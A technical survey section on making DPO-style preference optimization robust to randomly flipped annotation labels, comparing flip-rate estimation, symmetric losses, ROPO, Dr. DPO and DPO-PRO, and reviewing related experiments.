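Luo and colleagues describe the same obstacle for flips that can fall on any label. Clear-cut pairs determine the direction of the parameter vector, but only close pairs carry information about its length. A flip on a close pair looks like an ordinary win for the weaker response, so a steady share of such flips biases every estimate of the length. Luo and colleagues also calculate that, even if the true margin z is known and a label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or unflipped, the best guess about which it is will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|). This is 50% at a margin of zero and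 10% at 2.20. Estimating a constant flip rate is easier than finding the flipped labels because it needs only totals, but those totals have to include pairs whose clean probability is known or nearly certain.

In the literature on label noise, an anchor point is an example whose true class is certain. Patrini and colleagues looked for anchor points by training a classifier on the noisy labels. For each class, they took the example with the highest predicted probability and used its predicted class probabilities as estimates of the flip probabilities. For preferences, a designer can plant anchor points in the annotation queue, such as a correct answer paired with an unrelated paragraph. The share of these pairs labeled wrongly estimates the flip rate ε, with a standard error of √(ε(1 − ε)/m) for m labels. At ε = 0.2, 400 labels give a standard error of 2 percentage points.

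Imperfect anchors lead to overestimates of the flip rate. If the true rate is 0.2 and the better response would win only 95% of clean comparisons, the share of labels against it is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. With that as ε′, the margin in the worked example becomes 2.83, and a pair with p = 0.99 no longer has a finite margin. Anchors found by a trained model can instead lead to underestimates. A model that has memorized its training labels, including the flipped ones, predicts them with near certainty, so the estimated rate falls towards zero. Planted anchors also help only if annotators mislabel obvious pairs as often as hard ones, which is the assumption behind using a single rate for all pairs.

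### Tuning on noisy validation labels

A common alternative is to train with several values of ε′ and keep the policy that does best on held-out labels. These labels contain flips too, but for accuracy this matters less than one might expect. Suppose a policy ranks the two responses in agreement with a share a of the clean labels. It agrees with a noisy label either when it matches the clean label and no flip occurred, or when it contradicts the clean label and a flip did. Its expected accuracy on noisy labels is therefore

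(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

A policy's expected accuracy on noisy labels increases with its expected accuracy a on clean labels for every flip rate ε below one half, so the same policy is best on both. This requires flips to be symmetric and independent of the policies' mistakes. If annotators' errors favour longer answers, a policy that also favours them gains an undeserved advantage.

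Flipped validation labels shrink the differences in accuracy between policies. Accuracies of 70% and 68% on clean labels become 62% and 60.8% at a flip rate of 0.2, and 54% and 53.6% at 0.4. With 2,000 validation labels, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points. Evaluating both policies on the same pairs removes part of this error, but at high flip rates, choosing reliably between them still takes a large validation set.

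Accuracy is also limited as a guide to ε for a more basic reason, which is that it depends only on which response ranks higher. In the worked example, A ranks higher under every guess. Guesses differ in accuracy only where shared parameters turn uneven margins into wrong orderings, as in the example with three traits. When features are distributed the same way in all directions, even that difference disappears in the limit, and accuracy gives no information about the flip rate.

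Validation losses do depend on the size of the margin, but two obvious choices give the wrong answer. The following table evaluates the policy that rDPO learns in the worked example, using unlimited noisy validation labels:

| Assumed rate ε′ | Plain DPO loss | rDPO loss with the same ε′ | Likelihood loss with the same ε′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| 0.1 | 0.584 | 0.500 | 0.573 |
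| 0.2 (correct) | 0.677 | 0.325 | 0.573 |
| 0.25 | 1.032 | 0.098 | 0.573 |
| 0.3 | Rises without limit | Falls without limit | Approaches 0.577 |

The plain loss is lowest for the policy that fits the noisy probabilities, so choosing a flip rate by this loss leads to no correction. The rDPO loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss only at the true rate, and scoring each policy with the rDPO loss at its own guessed rate favours the highest guess. The likelihood loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded labels, so its values can be compared across guesses. For this one pair, it is the same for every rate up to 0.26 because the labels fit all of these rates equally well. If a correct model connected close pairs with near-certain ones, the likelihood loss would be lowest at the true rate.

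### Repeated labels and audits

Collecting several labels for the same pair gives a more precise estimate of its noisy win probability, but it doesn't separate flips from differences in annotators' choices. In the worked example, two independent labels disagree 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 38.5% of the time. If every annotator made the same choice and only flips caused disagreement, the rate would be 2ε(1 − ε). Setting this equal to 38.5% gives ε = 0.26 instead of the actual 0.2, and 0.26 is again the upper limit on the flip rate for this pair.

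Asking the same annotator to label a pair again can give a better estimate of the flip rate if her underlying choice stays fixed and only the random flips vary. At ε = 0.2, she would then disagree with her own earlier labels 32% of the time, and the calculation would give the correct rate. If she forgets the pair and chooses afresh, the calculation gives 0.26.

An audit compares a random sample of recorded labels with careful ones. The result depends on the auditor's task. If she can establish what the original annotator meant to choose, for example by asking, the share of reversed labels is a direct estimate of ε. If she makes her own choice between the responses, she will also disagree with correctly recorded labels. Let D₀ be the rate at which two careful choices for the same pair disagree, averaged over pairs. The auditor's disagreement with the recorded labels is then

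D = ε + (1 − 2ε)D₀.

In the worked example D₀ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and D is 0.308, so treating all disagreement as flips would overestimate the rate by half. A second auditor solves the problem. The two auditors' disagreement estimates D₀, and the formula gives

ε = (D − D₀)/(1 − 2D₀) = 0.128/0.64 = 0.2.

This works without anchor pairs because the relation between D and D₀ is linear, so it still holds when both are averaged over pairs with different win probabilities. It requires auditors who never mislabel a pair by accident and whose tastes match the original annotators'. The estimate is also imprecise when most pairs are nearly evenly matched, because it divides by 1 − 2D₀, which is then close to zero.

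Audited labels can also serve as a clean validation set. On clean labels, the plain DPO loss is lowest at the true margin, so choosing ε′ to minimize this loss gives 0.2 in the worked example. Luo and colleagues tuned all the methods in their simulations on clean validation data, which most users of preference data don't have.

### Estimating reliability during training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates label reliability while training the policy. Each annotator k has a reliability η_k, the probability that a recorded label matches the choice before any flip, so the flip rate is 1 − η_k. The method uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between inferring hidden quantities and fitting parameters. Dawid and Skene used it to estimate observers' error rates in 1979, and the 2013 Crowd-BT model included annotator reliabilities for pairwise comparisons.

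The hidden quantity here is whether a label is correct. For a label with margin z from an annotator with reliability η, the current policy implies a probability of

w = ησ(z) / [ησ(z) + (1 − η)σ(−z)]

that no flip occurred. The policy then trains on the loss −w log σ(z) − (1 − w) log σ(−z), with w held fixed during the step. The new reliability of each annotator is the average of w over that annotator's labels. In practice Cao and colleagues compute w for each small batch and move η a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

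The loss resembles cDPO with a separate smoothing weight for each label. In the worked example, the true margin and a reliability of 0.8 give w = 0.97 for labels that favor A and 0.31 for labels that favor B, which match the actual share of correct labels in each group. The average of w over all labels is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8, so the estimate of η does not change.

The gradient weight, w − σ(z), is the same as in the likelihood correction with ε = 1 − η. With a DPO loss, *RE-PO* is therefore the likelihood correction with a flip rate updated during training.

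Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates of η converge to the true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated policy, one that already gives the true clean win probabilities, and it excludes the case where all of these probabilities are one half. With such a policy, estimating ε is easy because p̃ and p together determine it. The hard part is obtaining calibrated probabilities from labels with an unknown share of flips.

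Without calibration, the update can settle on a wrong rate. If plain DPO has already fitted the noisy probability of 0.74, updating η for this policy leads to η = 1, because the policy matches the noisy labels without assuming any flips. A clean probability of 0.8 with η = 0.9 fits equally well. If nothing else in the data distinguishes these solutions, the result depends on the starting value and the course of training.

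At the start of training, all margins are zero, so w equals η for every label and the estimate doesn't move. If the model later memorizes its labels, each label gets a large margin, w approaches 1, and the estimated flip rate approaches zero. Joint estimation thus relies on a period in between, when the policy has learned general patterns but not individual labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as correct, so they start from instruction-tuned models.

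One experiment tested the estimates by adding flips to copies of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback, and training a model with half a billion parameters. The estimated reliability closely followed the reference value as the noise increased. When there were two simulated annotators and only one had flips added, the method tracked that annotator's falling reliability. The reference values came from GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs, so they measure agreement with another judge. That agreement also falls when pairs are ambiguous. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method detects added random flips, but weaker evidence that it measures the flip rate in the original labels.

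The trained policies mostly improved. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares responses with reference answers, the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 28.5% with plain DPO to 35.5%. The main datasets didn't identify annotators, so these runs used one reliability for all labels. This is consistent with the random-flip model, because two randomly assigned annotators with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 produce the same mixture of labels as one with 0.8.

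The gain over plain DPO depended on the starting value of η. On the benchmark that provides the headline result, training from the chosen value of 0.9 gave a gain of 7 points. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave scores of 30.9%, 31.1% and 31.4%, which were gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points. If training reliably found the true rate, the starting value should matter much less.

Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, which records the identities of 227 human annotators. Giving each annotator a separate reliability raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for the Mistral model and from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama 3 model. Most annotators received high reliabilities, but a minority received much lower ones. The method assumes that everybody shares one underlying preference, so it can assign a low reliability to an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes who never mislabels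 a pair.

### Two numbers for one dataset

Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset contains human comparisons of responses from an AI assistant. Published noise figures for it differ widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated noise ratio of 38.97%, while Chowdhury and colleagues got their best result on the dataset with an assumed flip rate of 10%.

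The higher figure comes from Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. Pan and colleagues score each response separately, whereas the flip rate concerns pairs. The public training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples, which suggests that each sample is a single response labeled as chosen or rejected.

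A classifier that sees one response at a time can disagree with the labels even when none of them are flipped. Suppose that response quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the better response in each pair is always labeled "chosen". A response of quality 0.6 is then labeled "rejected" 40% of the time, because its rival is better. The best possible classifier of this kind predicts "chosen" above 0.5 and "rejected" below, and it is wrong for 25% of responses.

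The other datasets in the same comparison fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of the samples in SHP, which also consists of comparisons (in this case between Reddit comments), but only 1.44% to 6.09% in three datasets that include ratings of individual responses. The pattern could have other causes, such as differences in annotation quality, but it is a strong reason not to use the percentages as flip rates. The 20% to 40% range that Cao and colleagues cite also covers more than reversed labels, since it refers to pairs that may be "corrupted or inconsistent".

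The 10% figure comes from tuning. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with ε′ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and measured how often it ranked the recorded winner higher on part of the test set. The lowest value, 0.1, gave the best result, so the optimum could be lower still. Accuracy is also a poor measure of ε, for the reasons above. Besides changing the correction, raising ε′ from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the constant that rDPO adds to every gradient weight from 0.125 to 2. A low value may have done better because it made training more stable.

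Held-out accuracy gives an upper limit on the flip rate ε. Under random flips, no policy can have an expected accuracy above 1 − ε on the noisy labels, so a model that predicts 70% of them correctly implies a flip rate of at most 30%, apart from sampling error. A model with accuracy reliably above 61% on the helpful-harmless comparisons would rule out 38.97% as their flip rate. Testing only the pairs on which a model is most confident can tighten the limit, provided that the test labels weren't used to select those pairs.

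If the true flip rate were 10% and someone used 38.97% in the rDPO loss, any pair with a clean win probability above 64% would have no finite optimal margin when fitted on its own. If the true rate were 38.97% and the guess were 10%, a pair with a clean win probability of 90% would get a margin of 0.45 instead of 2.20. That margin is much too small, but the policy would still prefer the right response.

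## Losses that resist random flips without knowing the rate

Comparing two policies by their accuracy on noisy validation labels doesn't require the flip rate. Some training losses don't require it either.

### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K at every margin z. If the clean label has margin z and flips occur at rate ε, the average loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)]

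= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

The noisy loss is therefore the clean loss multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant. For every ε below one half and in any class of policies, a policy that minimizes the average loss on clean labels also minimizes it on noisy labels. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry proved this for classifiers in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014). The rDPO correction would not change the minimizer, because it turns a symmetric loss into [ℓ(z) − εK]/(1 − 2ε).

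The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), is symmetric with K = 1. So is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat on either side. The logistic loss of DPO fails the condition. Its sum ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is 1.39 at z = 0, 2.41 at z = 2.2 and 5.01 at z = 5. With flips, the average DPO loss is

(1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + ε[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)],

and the second term penalizes large margins in either direction, which shrinks the margins that plain DPO learns.

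A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line, because ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z) makes it concave as well. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proposed one such line, 1 − z, as the "unhinged" loss in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. It falls without limit as z grows, so it needs a separate penalty to keep the margins finite. Any symmetric loss that is not a straight line is non-convex, so training may stop at a local minimum even for a log-linear policy.

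The proof also covers only the average loss over unlimited data. Flips shrink the difference in average loss between two policies by a factor of 1 − 2ε but hardly reduce the sampling error, so telling the policies apart still takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips. When a pair has only one label and that label is flipped, the sigmoid loss pushes the policy toward the wrong response, just as the DPO loss does.

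The gradient weight of the sigmoid loss is σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.09 at z = −2.2 and 0.007 at z = −5. Labels that contradict a confident policy therefore have little influence, whether or not they are correct, as under the likelihood correction. This can hurt performance in classification. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extended the theory to many classes and showed that it covers the mean absolute error, which with two classes is twice the sigmoid loss. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) found in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that the mean absolute error can perform poorly with deep networks on difficult datasets. The problem may be milder for preferences, because all margins start at zero, where the weight is largest, whereas a classifier with 100 classes starts by giving the right class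 a probability of about 1%, where the weight is small.

### Symmetric losses for preference data

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one and call the method SymPO. They argue that it withstands flips even when these are more common in one direction. A label records whether the first or the second response won, so swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs mixes both directions. The data should then behave as if every label had the same flip rate, πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂, where ε₁ is the flip rate when the first response wins, ε₂ is the rate when the second wins, and π is the share of pairs the first response wins.

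This works if each response is equally likely to come first, but not in general. In the earlier example, A wins 60% of clean comparisons, and 30% of choices of A and 10% of choices of B flip. If A always comes first, the formula gives a single rate of 22%, which would leave A ahead. But 54% of the labels favour B, so the sigmoid loss does too. Swapping positions afterwards doesn't help, because it doesn't change which response a label favours. If the flip rates depended on position instead and A came first half the time, A would win 56% of the labels, the same as with a uniform rate of 20%. The argument therefore applies to a bias towards one position, but not to Nishimori and colleagues' motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality.

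### What happens to the reward scale

For a pair that A wins with probability p, the expected sigmoid loss is

pσ(−z) + (1 − p)σ(z) = p − (2p − 1)σ(z).

If p is above one half, this expected loss keeps falling as the margin z grows, so the optimal margin is infinite whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. The ramp loss stops falling at z = 1, so any margin of 1 or more is optimal for both values of p. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proves more generally that if a symmetric loss identifies the likelier class at all, its optimal score depends only on which class is likelier. The class probability therefore cannot be recovered from that score.

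DPO needs that probability, because it determines how far the policy should move from the reference policy. Suppose that the reference policy produces A and B equally often, that A wins 55% of clean comparisons and that β = 1. A's reward is then 0.20 higher than B's, which we can set to zero. The policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average reward | KL penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
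| Reference policy | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Best policy (A 55% of the time) | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Always A | 0.201 | 0.693 | −0.492 |

The sigmoid loss leads to the policy in the last row, which is worse than no training on the objective DPO is meant to optimize. With β = 0.1 the damage is small, since always producing A scores 0.131 and the best policy scores 0.144. But β no longer affects the optimal policy, because the margin is infinite for every β. Only early stopping, limits on the parameters or an extra penalty can keep the policy near the reference.

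SymPO's guarantee avoids this difficulty by defining success as a higher average reward than the reference policy's, without a KL penalty. "Always A" therefore meets this standard. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a policy meets it if its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), ranks all responses correctly. The theorem assumes that the likelier winner always has the higher reward, that every possible pair can occur in the data, and that the reference policy gives every response some probability. It also requires the exact minimizer on unlimited data, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully extend to finite samples.

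The premise about pairs matters because a language model has to generalize. In the earlier example with three traits, the training pairs differed in one trait at a time. With the ramp loss, training that starts from zero and stops when the gradient vanishes gives each trait a value of 1. The policy then prefers a wrong response that is concise and polite, with a total value of 2, to a correct one that is neither, with a total value of 1. The ramp loss leads to this mistake at every flip rate, including zero, while plain DPO leads to it at a flip rate of 20% but not on clean labels.

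### IPO between the two

The squared loss of IPO, (z − ½)², equals z² − z + ¼. The linear term is symmetric, and z² is the same for either label, so flips affect only the linear term. IPO is in effect the unhinged loss with a penalty on large margins, so its optimum is finite and still reflects the strength of the preference.

The effect of flips on IPO is easiest to see in its objective. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, IPO maximizes the probability w that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty with strength τ. Flips turn w into ε + (1 − 2ε)w. Dropping the constant and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives

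w − [τ/(1 − 2ε)] · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Training IPO on flipped labels is therefore equivalent to training it on clean labels with a stronger penalty, 1.67 times as strong at ε = 0.2 and five times as strong at ε = 0.4. The policy stays closer to the reference than intended, but the solution is otherwise unchanged.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO reduces to linear regression for log-linear policies. Random flips at rate ε multiply the average label by 1 − 2ε, so they shrink the learned change in the parameters by the same factor without changing its direction. IPO doesn't need the symmetric features that plain DPO needs to preserve this direction.

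Whether IPO's squared loss counts as noise-tolerant depends on the definition. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, require only that a classifier trained on noisy labels be as accurate as one trained on clean labels, and find that the squared loss meets this requirement when flips are uniform. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, require that noisy and clean labels give the same optimal policy. They prove that IPO fails this requirement, using a pair whose margin shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε at flip rate ε.

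Keeping the clean ordering is useful only if that ordering is right. In the three-trait example, IPO trained on clean labels gives correctness a weight of 0.49 and the other traits 0.30 each, so it already scores the wrong response higher, at 0.60 to 0.49, and random flips preserve this mistake. IPO also restrains the policy only partly. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that its loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not each individual probability.

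### ROPO

Liang and colleagues add the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss instead of replacing it. Apart from a constant factor, their loss is

−log σ(z) + ασ(−z),

with α = 14 in their main experiments. The gradient weight is proportional to σ(−z)[1 + ασ(z)], and they scale it to a maximum of 1. At α = 14 it is 0.34 at z = 2.2, close to 1 at z = 0, 0.54 at z = −2.2 and 0.27 at z = −5. It never falls below 0.25 for labels that contradict the policy, because the DPO term always contributes.

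Their noise-tolerance theorem covers only the sigmoid term. Under the theorem, if the flip rate is constant, symmetric and below one half, the policy with the lowest expected loss gives the likelier winner a win probability of 1, with or without flips. The proof minimizes the loss for each pair separately, so it requires unlimited data and a policy that can fit every pair. The premises are slightly inconsistent, because a win probability of 1 requires an infinite margin, which is normally impossible on the closed and bounded parameter space that the theory also assumes. The two-line proof above fixes this by showing that clean and noisy labels give the same minimizer in any policy class.

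The full loss has no such guarantee and is not noise-tolerant. For a pair that A wins in a share q of the labels, its optimum satisfies

σ(z) − q = α(2q − 1)σ(z)σ(−z).

In the worked example with α = 14, this gives a margin of 4.79 on clean labels and 3.32 on labels with 20% flips, both above the true margin of 2.20. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because it leads to softer preferences, which they think could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

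ROPO also filters the data. It alternates between training the policy and discarding a fixed share of the labels with the highest loss (20% of all labels by default). For each discarded pair, it generates three new responses to the prompt, ranks the original responses above them, and adds the comparison with the lowest loss to the data. Liang and colleagues prove that, when the label weights must add up to a fixed total, the best choice is to give full weight to the labels with the lowest losses and drop the rest. They also argue that alternating the two steps converges, because neither step can raise the objective. They do not prove that the dropped labels are the flipped ones.

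Another theorem compares how well the two losses separate clean from flipped labels before training has finished. At a flip rate of 30%, with two pairs whose better response wins 60% of the time, separating the labels requires predicted probabilities within 4 percentage points of their optimum under the DPO loss, but only within 50 points of the sigmoid loss's own optimum. ROPO was also tested on summaries of Reddit posts with artificially flipped labels. Among the fifth of labels with the highest ROPO loss, 60% were flipped, compared with about 34% when labels were ranked by DPO loss.

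However, the theorem assumes that a clean label always favours the more likely winner, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model some clean labels favour the other response. In the worked example, the 80 genuine labels for B have the same loss as the 180 flipped ones. Discarding 200 of these 260 labels leaves 740 labels for A and 60 for B, which corresponds to a margin of 2.51. This happens to be close to the true 2.20, but discarding all 260 would remove all evidence that anyone prefers B. The evidence that ROPO is robust as a complete method is therefore experimental.

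### Dr. DPO

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst-case loss over all data distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. Using the literal worst case is a poor choice for random flips because it gives extra weight to the labels with the highest loss. Once the policy has started to learn the preferences, flipped labels are over-represented among those.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO ("distributionally robustifying DPO") to deal with unreliable data points and with misjudged rankings, which it calls pairwise noise. For the rankings, it uses the loss

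−β′ log(average of σ(z)^(1/β′)),

where β′ is an additional setting. This reduces the weight of high-loss labels, the opposite of the literal worst case. As β′ grows, the loss approaches that of plain DPO.

The claim in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* is that Dr. DPO mitigates noise, which is weaker than a statement that flips leave the optimum unchanged. For one setting, the stronger statement follows from the proof for symmetric losses. At β′ = 1, the average inside the logarithm is 1 minus the average sigmoid loss, so the two losses have the same minimizer, and no flip rate below one half can move it. The margins are then infinite too. For β′ above 1, a pair with a free margin has its optimum at

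z = [β′/(β′ − 1)] · ln(p̃/(1 − p̃)),

which is the plain DPO margin multiplied by a constant. With β′ = 2, the worked example has a margin of 4.39 on clean labels and 2.09 on flipped ones. The second figure is near the true 2.20 only because the exaggeration and the shrinkage nearly cancel for this pair. For p = 0.6 the margin is 0.48 instead of 0.41, and for p = 0.99 it is 2.70 instead of 4.60.

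Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross entropy has the same optima, since it is a decreasing function of σ(z)^(1/β′) for each label. It interpolates between the logistic loss and the mean absolute error, and changing β′ moves Dr. DPO between the same two losses. These results are for the average over the whole dataset, so they hold only approximately in practice, where training computes the logarithm for each small batch. The evidence for β′ above 1 is experimental. *CompassDPO* (2026), for example, found Dr. DPO to be the strongest existing method in its tests with random flips.

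### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that earlier robust versions of DPO guard against changes in prompts and responses as well as labels, which makes them too cautious, and that they rely on heuristic approximations. Their method, DPO-PRO, treats only the preference probability as uncertain. It starts from an estimate q that A beats B, such as a share of votes or a score from a language model acting as judge, and considers every probability p′ with

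(p′ − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets the size of the range. It then trains on the value of p′ that gives the current policy the highest loss. If the policy favours A, that is the lowest value, q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or zero if this is negative.

Since ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z, the result is the DPO loss plus a penalty proportional to the size of the margin. When the policy favours A, the penalty is

min{q, √(ρq(1 − q))} · z.

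Kim and colleagues prove this equivalence and describe the term as a penalty on overconfidence. For small ρ, its coefficient is largest at q = 0.5 and goes to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. The penalty resembles the term εz that cDPO adds to the DPO loss, but it depends on the estimated preference and always pulls the margin towards zero.

The equivalence is exact, but it does not guarantee robustness to random flips. In the worked example, with q = 0.74 and ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO trains on a probability of 0.60 and learns a margin of 0.41, less than half that of plain DPO. Random flips always move a probability towards one half, so if the noisy value is 0.74, the clean one is at least 0.74. DPO-PRO's worst case of 0.60 is below that, so random flips could not have produced the data from it. This caution makes sense if the estimate could be wrong in either direction, for instance because a judge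 model is biased.

DPO-PRO is also no different from plain DPO on the most common kind of dataset, which has a single label per pair. In that case q is 0 or 1, so the range shrinks to a point and the two losses are the same. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, which requires the user to choose a rate.

### Optimal margins with and without flips

The following table gives the optimal margin for a close pair and a clear pair at flip rates of 0% and 20%, assuming unlimited labels. The margin is always positive for the likelier winner.

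| Loss | p = 0.6, clean | p = 0.6, flipped | p = 0.9, clean | p = 0.9, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.41 | 0.24 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| Sigmoid | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Ramp | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 2.04 | 1.48 | 4.79 | 3.32 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 4.39 | 2.09 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.42 | 0.41 |

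Only the sigmoid and ramp losses have the same optimum with and without flips, but they also have the same optimum for both pairs. On a single pair, no loss that works without the flip rate can have an optimum that stays the same under flips but varies with the clean probability, because the same labels fit several combinations of flip rate and clean probability, and the loss must give all of them the same margin.

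## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

The optimal margins above hold for unlimited labels and a policy that can fit every pair. Training runs on language models test whether a correction still helps when data are limited and pairs share weights. Most of these experiments flip a random share of the labels in an existing preference dataset. The added flips are independent, symmetric and equally likely for every pair, and the experimenter knows their rate, so they satisfy the noise premises of the rDPO theorems by construction. Good results on such data are evidence that the method works for neural networks, where those theorems guarantee little. They are much weaker evidence that it handles annotators' own errors, which may not satisfy the same premises.

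### The original rDPO experiments

In 2024 Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task with a known reward. They gave gpt2-large, a small language model, the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews and trained it to continue them in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The model wrote four continuations of each opening, giving six pairs, and they kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. This left 10,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They flipped labels with probability 0.4.

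After 1,000 training steps on flipped labels, rDPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, SLiC reached 0.90, plain DPO 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. rDPO had reached 0.99 by 200 steps, while plain DPO fell from 0.93 at 200 steps to 0.72 at 400, then rose to 0.88 at 600. With a separate reward model and PPO, the corrected loss gave 0.94, the smoothed loss 0.87 and the plain loss 0.78, so smoothing did help in that comparison.

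Because of the filter, the clean label always marks the response with the higher reward, unlike in the Bradley-Terry model. With clean labels, the better response in every pair therefore has a win probability of 1, and flips reduce it to 0.6. If each pair's margin could be fitted separately, plain DPO would settle at a margin of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, IPO at 0.10 and cDPO at 0.08. At β = 0.1, the value used in this experiment, these margins multiply the odds of the better response by 58, 2.7 and 2.2. The results follow the same order, including the near tie between IPO and cDPO, although the rewards also depend on shared weights and limited training.

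The optimal margin for rDPO and the true margin are both infinite, so the experiment can't test rDPO's main theoretical advantage over losses that exaggerate preferences, which is that it learns a finite margin correctly. The score also ignores the KL penalty, so a policy that wrote the same enthusiastic sentence every time could reach 0.99. All methods in the DPO family used the same β, but plain DPO with a smaller β would have moved further from the reference policy and might have closed part of the gap.

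The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless data without added flips. An automatic judge compared each policy's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues report the percentage improvement in this win rate over the starting model:

| Policy | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-large | Llama-2-13b-chat | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7b | GPT-4 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

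rDPO's advantage is 2.1 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger one. The paper gives no margin of error for either figure. The comparison also slightly favours rDPO, because the researchers chose its assumed flip rate, 0.1, based on its accuracy on part of the test set. They then used the same rate for cDPO, which might have done better with a lower one.

rDPO could achieve a higher win rate even if none of the labels were flipped. On clean labels, assuming a flip rate of 0.1 exaggerates every margin, which moves the policy further from the reference, much as a smaller β would. If β was too large for this dataset, that effect alone would have raised rDPO's win rate.

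### How plain DPO degrades

The IMDb experiment used a single flip rate. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the rate from 5% to 50% in five-point steps, but only for plain DPO. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarize Reddit posts and to answer questions from the helpful part of Anthropic's data. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model both to determine the correct labels and to judge the results. They measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the trained model beats the starting model, and averaged it over five to ten training runs.

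Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the flip rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Liang and colleagues later cited the 30-point figure without mentioning that it came from flip rates above 40%, which makes DPO look more fragile at ordinary flip rates than it appears from the data. The trained model still won more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, but it won less than half the time at 50%, where the labels carry no information, so training on them made the model worse.

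The accelerating decline fits the random-flip model. For an even pair, 1,000 labels with a 30% flip rate carry as much information as 160 clean ones. That number falls to 40 at a 40% flip rate and 10 at 45%. The fit is only qualitative, because a win rate need not fall in proportion to information.

Gao and colleagues also compared random flips with two other kinds of noise, Bradley-Terry choices and labels from a reward model with Gaussian errors. All three did similar harm when they disagreed with the correct labels at the same rate. Im and Li's analysis gave a similar result for Bradley-Terry choices. The measure of success matters in both cases, because a win rate counts which response the judge prefers but not by how much.

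Raising β did not protect the policy from flipped labels and sometimes lowered the win rate. Increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, clearly lowered the win rate. The result for β is unsurprising because flips already shrink the learned margins, and a larger β keeps the policy even closer to its reference.

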